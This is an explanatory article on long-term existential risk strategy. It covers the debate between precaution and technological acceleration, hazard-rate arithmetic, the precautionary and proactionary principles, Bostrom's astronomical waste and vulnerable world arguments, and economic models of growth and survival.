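# Precaution and acceleration in long-term risk strategy

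## The choice between speed and restraint, and how risk is measured

Long-term risk strategy is the study of how people alive now can keep humanity from destroying itself or ruining its future. Technological progress has produced vaccines, cheap food and longer lives, but also nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. The philosophers, economists and AI researchers who study long-term risk disagree about how fast technology should advance. Some think humanity should slow down, some think it should hurry, and others think the overall speed matters less than which inventions come first. They also disagree about whether dangerous technology is safer with a few very large institutions or with many smaller ones.

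The argument is older than AI, though AI is now the clearest case. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find similar calls for restraint in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 environmental report from the Club of Rome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could bring cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). These benefits would be large, since 170,000 people die every day, but superintelligence might also escape human control and kill everyone.

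A society can build a potentially dangerous technology as fast as possible, wait while researchers work on safety, or refuse to build it. People whom the technology could have saved will die if the society waits, but hurrying could kill everyone. Bostrom compares the society to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. Writers he disagrees with compare it to a healthy person playing Russian roulette. Which comparison fits better depends on the size and timing of the risks, and on whose lives the society counts.

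### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. For a single person, the equivalents are death and an irreversible coma. A broken leg does not count because it heals. The two world wars and the Spanish flu were not existential catastrophes either, because humanity recovered from them. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that they barely show on a graph of world population.

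People can survive an existential catastrophe. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the examples of a collapse so complete that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime rules the whole planet and nobody can escape it. The second is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

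The exact boundary matters to the dispute about speed. Bostrom's 2012 paper has four classes of existential risk:

- extinction before humanity reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the most advanced technology that is feasible
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets that far
- flawed realization, in which it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair
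- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and then loses them

Under this scheme, a permanent ban on new technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if people lived comfortably under it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define existential catastrophe more narrowly, as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so a comfortable standstill would not qualify.

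Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should refer to a loss of expected value instead. The two measures can differ. For example, a war that left a good future possible but very unlikely would destroy most of the expected value and perhaps none of the potential.

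### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

The hazard rate is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Individuals have hazard rates too. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08 percent chance of dying in a given year, according to the life tables Bostrom uses. If that rate never rose with age, the person could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

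Nobody has a life table for humanity. For natural dangers such as asteroids, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one chance in 870,000 per year, drawn from the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. Human-made risk is much harder to pin down. A common figure is 0.1 percent a year, which goes back to the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner set up their own simulation to match it. In 2012 Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 percent, and he warned that such numbers rest heavily on subjective judgment. (A steady 0.1 percent a year comes to just under 10 percent in a century, so the figures are roughly compatible, but that is not much of a check when both are guesses.)

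Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The sum also works for a limited period: for a twenty-year-old at a steady 0.07 percent a year, forty years add up to 0.028. Writing X for humanity's cumulative risk, the chance of surviving forever is

S = e^(−X)

where e is the constant 2.718. The formula is a shortcut for multiplying years together. With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of getting through one year is 0.999, the chance of getting through two is 0.999 × 0.999, and the chance of getting through a thousand is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is about 0.37. Adding up 0.001 a thousand times gives 1, and e^(−1) is also about 0.37. Cumulative risk is therefore not itself a probability, and it can be larger than 1. "Forever" also needs a qualification, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risks out of the sum. Strictly, S is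 the chance that humanity never destroys itself.

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent but halves every century, the first century adds about 0.072 to cumulative risk, the second 0.036, the third 0.018, and so on, for a total of 0.144. Humanity would then have an 87 percent chance of surviving forever, since e^(−0.144) is about 0.87, and half of the cumulative risk would fall in the first hundred years.

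A falling hazard rate is not enough by itself, because it can fall too slowly. If it drops to half its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on, it approaches zero, but its sum over the centuries still grows without limit.

| Hazard rate, starting at 0.1% a year | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
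| Constant | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … century by century | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The three paths look much alike for the first hundred years. Anyone who thinks the hazard rate is substantial today and still hopes for a very long future has to hope for a path like the one in the bottom row. Such a path is known as a time of perils, a limited period of unusually high existential risk followed by very low risk.

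### State risk and transition risk

State risk continues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology, and it ends once that step is complete. Bostrom's heart patient faces a state risk from living with the disease, which carries a small chance of death every day, and a transition risk from the operation, which carries a larger chance of death on a single day.

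Holding nuclear arsenals is a state risk for humanity, and so is living on a planet that asteroids can hit. The asteroid example comes from the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Others call step risks "transition risks". In a conference talk on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) used a frontier virology lab and an AI whose effects are immediate but unknown in advance as examples of transition risk.

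The distinction between state risk and transition risk matters for acceleration, which means reaching each level of technology sooner than would otherwise happen. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous state, so there is some reason to leave that state quickly. Transition risk generally does not depend on how long the transition takes, so it gives no general reason to hurry or delay.

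Most real choices mix the two. Suppose a society lives with a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and could end that risk with a technology that has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone when it arrives. Ten years of delay lowers its chance of survival by about one percentage point. Waiting therefore improves its odds if ten years of safety research would bring the 5 percent down to 3, but worsens them if the research would only bring it down to 4.5. This calculation covers only the society's survival and leaves out everyone who dies of ordinary causes during the ten years.

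### Whose lives count

Whether those deaths should change the answer is a moral question. People who hold the person-affecting view, as the term is used here, judge a choice by its effects on those who already exist. People who hold the impersonal view judge it by all the lives it leads to, including those of people who may never exist.

The philosopher Derek Parfit separated the two in 1984 with a comparison that Bostrom's 2012 paper quotes. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would deprive humanity of that time. Someone who counts only existing people will agree with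 the majority, because the first war kills 99 percent of them and the second kills only 1 percent more.

Bostrom quantified Parfit's point. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, at least 10 million billion more lives of normal length are possible. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point then saves, on average, 100 million lives. For someone who counts only the eight billion or so people alive today, the same reduction saves about 80. The larger figure depends on two assumptions that Bostrom states: that the value of lives adds up, and that a life is worth the same whether or not the person already exists. People who hold the person-affecting view reject the second assumption.

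People who agree that extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves disagree about why. Andreas Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that other people will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of good lives still to come, but others explain it differently.

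A writer can also work out what a view implies without holding it. Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting stance throughout, but he wrote in an online discussion of the paper that he would not argue the stance is correct. He considers it one component of a more plausible, more complicated view.

### Discounting and relative risk aversion

Discounting for pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. At 3 percent a year, the medium rate in Bostrom's calculations, a benefit a century away counts for about 5 percent of the same benefit today. At his low rate of 1.5 percent, it counts for about 23 percent. Small changes in the rate make a large difference to the value of the whole future. If life stays equally good forever, the whole future is worth 33 years of the present at 3 percent and 1,000 years at 0.1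 percent. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner choosing on society's behalf would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a tiny long-run risk of extinction, especially when the discount rate is low and AI-driven growth is fast.

Relative risk aversion, written gamma, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if gamma is 2, and an eighth as much if gamma is 3. The same idea can apply to years of life. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even if they also received $10,000. They would lose no years on average, but they would refuse because they value the years they already expect more than the extra ones.

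In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) shows how much can depend on gamma. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance per year of ending the world, and he works out how long a society should run it. The society should stop when a year of life becomes worth more than ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption, or roughly $250,000 against annual consumption of $40,000 per person. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the figure rises towards ten, and gamma determines how quickly.

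| Gamma | Years to run the AI | Consumption rises to | Chance of ending the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The last column uses the survival formula again. Forty years at 1 percent a year give a cumulative risk of 0.4, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. The results change sharply between the first row and the second because consumption alone, even if infinite, can improve a life by only a limited amount when gamma is above 1, whereas there is no such limit when gamma is 1.

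Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1 percent figure for illustration. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the society should not run the AI at all for any of the three values of gamma. The discount rate does not affect any of these results because, in this simple model, the extra consumption and the lost lives both last forever, so discounting shrinks them equally.

### The main positions

Advocates of precaution would restrain an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, because the harm could be very large or irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, want a global ban on advanced AI. Others see growth as a route to safety, including Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) in a later version of their paper. They hold that technological development can bring protective inventions sooner and make societies rich enough to pay for caution. Another argument for speed is that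 people alive today who would otherwise die of age or disease may gain from an early breakthrough, even a dangerous one. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. One form of this is differential technology development, which speeds up protective technologies and delays dangerous ones. People who distrust concentrated institutions fear that a bank, company or government can become too big to fail, and that when it does fail it will cause widespread damage.

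## The case for precaution when losses cannot be undone

The case for precaution starts from the fact that a government can later lift a ban on a harmless product but may be unable to undo the harm from permitting a lethal one. Lawmakers applied this reasoning to pollution long before philosophers applied it to extinction. German environmental policy in the mid-1970s rested on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which English speakers came to call the precautionary principle. By the time the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) criticised the principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, at least fourteen international documents contained versions of it.

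### Weak and strong precaution

Those documents contain different versions of the precautionary principle. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Governments can still weigh costs against benefits, and people who want a restriction still have to argue for it.

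The United Nations World Charter for Nature (1982) contains a stronger form of the precautionary principle, under which an activity should not go ahead while its possible harms are poorly understood. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide, and the only evidence against it is one worrying animal study. Under the weak form, a regulator may restrict the pesticide or decide that restricting it would cost too much. Under the strong form, the company has to show that the pesticide is safe before selling it.

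In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law. Combined with the human right to life, they say, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. The argument depends on precaution's legal status, which governments dispute. In 2002 John Graham said the US government considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn", though it supported precautionary approaches.

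### Risks on both sides

Few people object to weak precaution, which is like buying a smoke alarm. Sunstein rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". A drug regulator who holds back a new medicine protects patients from side effects but leaves other patients with the disease. Both choices may do serious harm and nobody can prove either safe, so a regulator who applied the strong principle consistently could neither approve the medicine nor withhold it.

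Sunstein thinks so many people find the principle useful because they see only some of the risks. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so a side effect weighs more with them than a cure they never received. They tend to believe that nature is benign. They worry more about plane crashes, which come easily to mind, than about heat waves. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and they overlook the harm that regulation can do.

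This explains well how people misuse the principle, but it does not show that the risks on the two sides are always equal or of the same kind. A regulator that wrongly withholds a medicine for a year can later approve it. Someone who reserves strong precaution for irreversible harms will face Sunstein's dilemma much less often, but may still face it because inaction can sometimes be irreversible too.

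### Sunstein's rules for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein later proposed narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay to keep their options open. He borrows the reasoning from finance, where an option is the right to make a choice later.

A made-up example shows what the option to wait can be worth. Suppose a new organism has an even chance of being safe, and releasing it would bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and do damage worth 80 if it is not. Releasing it today is worth 10 on average, so a simple cost-benefit test favours release. But suppose a year of study would settle whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefits to 90. The regulator would then release the organism only if it proved safe, which is worth 45 on average, 35 more than releasing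 it today. If the regulator could recall the organism after release, most of that advantage would disappear, because the release itself could serve as the test.

His other rule, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle, recommends special precautions against worst-case scenarios. Sunstein (2006) gives three grounds for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. Third, some dangers involve uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, rather than risk, where they are known. Nobody can calculate an expected value under uncertainty, so it becomes more reasonable to compare the worst cases.

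The first two grounds for precaution correct for bad judgment and bad politics. A perfectly clear-headed planner with reliable probabilities would not need them and could decide by doing the arithmetic. Nassim Taleb, a writer on probability and former trader, thinks that even this planner would be wrong to rely on arithmetic for one class of risk.

### Why ruin differs from ordinary loss

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish harm from ruin. A business that has one chance in 10,000 each day of a fire costing $1 million loses $100 a day on average. It can insure against that loss and rebuild after a fire. Ruin leaves no chance to make up the loss through later gains, as when a gambler loses their last chip or a species goes extinct.

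Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and survives has the same reason to take it again. If they keep taking it, the chance that they will have been ruined is 63 percent after 10,000 rounds and over 99 percent after 50,000, and it approaches certainty as the rounds continue. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

The theorem holds when every round carries the same risk. If each round were half as dangerous as the one before, the chance of ruin over an endless series would be only about 0.02 percent. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against repeatedly taking small existential gambles, but a weaker one against a single gamble that makes later ones unnecessary.

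Taleb and colleagues also argue that even a minute probability of ruin outweighs every finite benefit. They measure harm as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts, and since ruin lasts forever, they say its harm is infinite. But if humanity's future is finite, as it will be if it ends when the stars burn out, the loss is enormous but not infinite, and probabilities matter again. The argument also cannot rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin, since both come out infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for three billion years. That answer covers background natural hazards, but it does not help a society that must choose between a dangerous new technology and the dangerous old ones it already has.

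Their reply to the charge that precaution leads to paralysis is more convincing. They would apply the principle only where harm could be irreversible and spread through a whole system, and would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis everywhere else. The test is whether the parts of the system are connected. When accidents are local and independent, no single one dominates the total harm, just as no one person dominates the total weight of a large group, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. When failures are connected, a single event can dominate the total, much as one person can own more than the poorest two billion. A calm record is therefore weak evidence that a connected system is safe. Financial data from the 1980s onwards looked so stable that people called the period "the great moderation", until the crash of 2008.

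By this test, Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. The Parrott Lab, a plant science group at the University of Georgia, calls the case against the crops mathematics without biology. The lab takes the fear to be that modified genes will spread into other crops, farmers everywhere will plant the result, and a new disease will then destroy the world's food supply. It replies that this scenario ignores biological constraints. Applying the principle therefore still requires evidence. The dispute shifts from how likely a disaster is to whether it could spread worldwide, and specialists have to settle that too.

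### The proactionary principle

The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. He holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, perhaps critical, to humanity. Under his principle, people who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof. They should assess risks by the available science instead of popular perception, and count the opportunities the restriction would destroy as well as its direct costs. Any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

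More's supporting evidence is that the uses of the most useful inventions were neither obvious nor well understood when people first made them. A regulator who demanded proof of safety and benefit at that stage would have blocked many of them.

In theory, the proactionary principle could justify very strict controls, because a proportionate response to a 1 percent chance of extinction is a large one, particularly if future generations count. It conflicts with the precautionary principle when nobody knows the probability. Max More would let the inventor proceed until someone produces evidence of danger. Taleb and colleagues answer that when the danger is ruin, the evidence by definition comes too late. The historical record does not refute them, because it includes only inventions whose harms people survived and could learn from.

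### The cost of a second's delay

More's complaint about lost opportunities has a much larger version. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses for every second it delays settling space. He limited the calculation to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and made one estimate for biological humans and another for minds simulated on computers.

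| Step | Biological humans | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People per star at any one time | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| Possible lives per century | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | over 10^13 | about 10^29 |

The 10^25 figure is the computing power one star might supply, 10^42 operations a second, divided by the 10^17 or fewer that a human brain is thought to perform. The last row divides by the roughly three billion seconds in a century. Even the cautious column gives more than ten trillion lives a second.

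Bostrom concludes that for a utilitarian who counts all possible lives equally, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", although he admits that the value lost to delay looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Delay shortens the good future slightly, whereas an existential catastrophe removes all of it. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would gain 1 percent of those years on average, so it would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

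This last step depends only on the length of the future, not on the number of stars. The figure of ten trillion lives a second, which makes delay seem terrible, multiplies the loss from extinction by the same amount, so it cancels out. By the same arithmetic, ten years of delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million.

Discounting drastically shortens the delay that a gain in safety can justify. At 0.1 percent a year, which makes the whole future worth 1,000 years of the present, one percentage point of safety justifies about ten years of delay, compared with 10 million years without discounting. At 1.5 percent it justifies eight months, and at 3 percent, four months. Bostrom notes that his claim about the enormous losses from delay can hold under some discounting. His ranking of safety above speed is more sensitive to the discount rate, which accounts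 for most of the difference between his position and that of an economist using a 3 percent rate.

In the same paper, he also acknowledged that people who hold a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive today may not live to see a late breakthrough. Confusingly, many later writers use his title phrase to mean the loss from extinction rather than the loss from delay, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*.

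### Bringing forward the end

Bostrom assumed that reaching a better future sooner is a benefit, though a comparatively small one. Ord questions whether it is a benefit at all. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, including science, the economy and social norms, a year ahead of schedule. If life keeps getting better, every later year is better than it would have been. But humanity will end some day, and the value of the burst depends on whether it also changes that date.

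Take a very short future in which the quality of life rises from 1 to 5 over five years:

| | Quality of life, year by year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

If humanity's end date is fixed, as with an asteroid or the death of the sun, advancing progress by a year replaces a poor year with an excellent one. If the end comes at a certain stage of development, humanity loses the poor year and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. Progress might bring forward endings such as nuclear war, exhausted resources and accumulated bureaucracy.

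Past improvements in living standards cannot show which case humanity is in. Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because their models usually assume an infinite future, so there is always another, better year to borrow from. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme. Discounting the future also hides the problem, because it gives almost no weight to the final years.

He does not conclude that progress is bad, and he suggests how advancing it could still be justified. Suppose the final years would be ten times as good as the present one. Advancing progress always gives up one present year, worth 1, and gains an extra final year, worth 10, if the end date is fixed. The expected gain is then larger than the loss if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the date is fixed, which is a fairly low threshold for an optimist about the far future. The threshold rises if the improvement levels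 off. If the final years are only twice as good as today, the chance has to be above 50 percent.

Ord doubts that progress would lengthen the future much by protecting humanity from natural disasters, because the fossil record suggests that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, while human-made risks seem to be larger and growing. For economists who see growth as a source of safety, the main question is whether progress can also reduce the human-made risks.

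### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to think that development itself might lead to disaster, which Ord's argument requires. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it has no way to undo an invention.

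Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In September 1933, Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine", and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. But nobody knew in 1933 that it would be hard. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

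The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many people act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

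Bostrom sorts the ways in which such a world could come to grief into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
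| 2b | A great many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated users would go ahead | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

Bombs that are easy to make could devastate civilization even if very few people used them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which means over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He guesses that halving this group would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would take thousands of attackers to devastate civilization or just one.

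Early nuclear weapons research offers a real precedent for hidden dangers. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the yield estimate and not in the calculation about the atmosphere.

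None of this gives the probability that a black ball exists. Bostrom considers the question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. His threshold for harm is also lower than existential catastrophe, and includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Civilization could recover from such an event, so the hypothesis could be true even if the chance of extinction were small.

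Bostrom rejects a halt to all technological development because he considers it unrealistic and an existential catastrophe in itself. If some possible invention would destroy civilization under present conditions, slower development would only delay it, unless people used the time to build defences or change those conditions. He favours giving up especially dangerous research, such as work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and regards much stronger policing and global governance as the only general protection.

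### The objection from tiny probabilities

Bostrom calculated in 2012 that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If he is right, almost any story about the end of the world seems to justify almost any sacrifice, and a critic can invent dangers faster than anyone can rule them out. Sunstein's warning about neglecting probability also applies, since people can stop asking how likely an outcome is when it is vivid enough.

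The objection damages Taleb's argument from infinite costs, under which a chance of one in a trillion counts as much as one in ten. It does less damage to the comparison between speed and safety, because the common estimates of existential risk, though guesses, are 10 to 20 percent in a century, which is not tiny. The case for avoiding such a risk also does not depend on counting trillions of future people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, which is more than die in a year from all causes. The objection has more force when one person or small charity is deciding what to do, because their own effect on the risk may be minute.

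Estimates of very small probabilities are also hard to trust in either direction. Physicists have studied whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth and found the chance negligible. Bostrom notes that a hidden flaw in the analysis is far more likely than the disaster. If one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error, an estimate of one in a billion cannot justify that much confidence. But an error in the analysis does not mean that the danger is real, and treating every possible error as a reason to stop would rule out building anything.

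### The objection that standing still is not safe

A society that waits remains exposed to the dangers it already has. Sunstein's drug regulator faced this problem on a smaller scale than a world with nuclear arsenals does. Some advocates of growth add that economies are more stable when they expand by 3 to 5 percent a year. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that it is a reason to speed up progress when growth is 2 percent and may be a reason not to when growth is 5 percent. He also accepts that progress may be better than stasis. His argument, like most of the case for precaution, concerns how fast to progress, including whether to delay by ten years, rather than whether to halt progress permanently.

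Even so, the objection greatly reduces the delay that safety can justify. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds only if nothing kills humanity in the meantime. If the only danger during the delay were natural, and stayed below Ord's limit of 1 in 1,000 per century, a gain of one percentage point in safety would justify waiting at least 1,000 years. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, a common estimate, the same gain would justify waiting ten years. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on where the present risk comes from. A pause in research would suspend any risk from developing new technologies, but not the risk from existing missiles and pathogens.

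## The case that faster growth makes long-run survival more likely

If new technology and greater wealth help people defend against existing missiles and pathogens, or give them up, slower progress prolongs the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this idea into an economic model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which he posted online under his first name (leopold, 2019). He and the economist Philip Trammell have since replaced it with a different model, and the figures below come from the December 2024 draft of their paper.

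### Less time at each level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world without policy, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology means everything people know how to do, from engineering a virus to making a vaccine against it, so a higher level can be more or less dangerous than a lower one. Technology advances without limit and passes each level once.

Cumulative risk comes to the same total if it is a sum over levels of technology instead of over years. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there:

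X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed of progress at that level, so 1/Ȧ is the time each unit of progress takes. Doubling the speed halves every level's contribution to the cumulative hazard.

A made-up example has three dangerous stages of technology, followed by a safe one:

| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Risk at normal speed (50 years a stage) | Risk at double speed (25 years a stage) |
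|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| All later stages | practically 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Chance of surviving forever | | 78% | 88% |

After fifty years, the faster society has a cumulative risk of 0.1, twice that of the slower society, because it has already been through the most dangerous stage. That is a good reason to slow down for somebody who cares only about those fifty years, but not for somebody who cares about the whole future. This reverses the usual assumption that concern for the distant future favours caution.

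A society that stopped at stage 1 forever would do worst. Its hazard rate would stay at 0.1 percent, so after 250 years it would have taken on as much risk as the slower society ever does, and the total would keep growing until catastrophe was certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

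The argument works only if humanity is in a time of perils, a dangerous period with a safe stage to reach afterwards. Without a safe stage, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration can only make it happen sooner. Acceleration therefore either raises the chance of surviving forever or leaves it unchanged. The argument also applies only to lasting progress. A boom that raises technology for a few years and then collapses can add to cumulative risk, because society is exposed to a more dangerous level of technology without getting past it.

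### Safety on a fixed calendar

A second condition is that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which this fails. The hazard rate is A multiplied by x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as protective tools and policies improve, at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. If x falls as 1/(1+t)², where t is time, and A grows as (1+t)^k, where a higher k means faster growth, then the hazard rate is (1+t)^(k−2). Its sum over all future time is finite, as long-run survival requires, only if k is below 1.

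The effect is easier to see with t in centuries and a hazard rate that starts at 0.1 percent a year:

| k | Technology after a century | Cumulative risk | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times today's | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times today's | 1 | 37% |
| 1 or more | at least twice today's | infinite | 0% |

Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the chance of survival from 82 percent to zero. Stagnation, which was fatal in the first model, is now the safest choice because protection keeps improving while the danger stays the same.

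Much of the dispute about speed depends on which model is closer to the truth. Vaccine design probably improves with the rest of biology, but trust between rival governments may simply take years to build. For AI, a reader of leopold's post cited an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that unsafe AI gains more than safe AI from extra computing power, and that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people. If so, general growth brings the danger forward by more than the protection.

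In two recent models of AI development, safety research can continue while capabilities stand still. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between state risk and transition risk to AI. In this analysis, slower progress by itself increases risk because it adds months of exposure to each AI system in use, whereas a pause suspends the risk of training stronger systems and gives safety researchers time to work.

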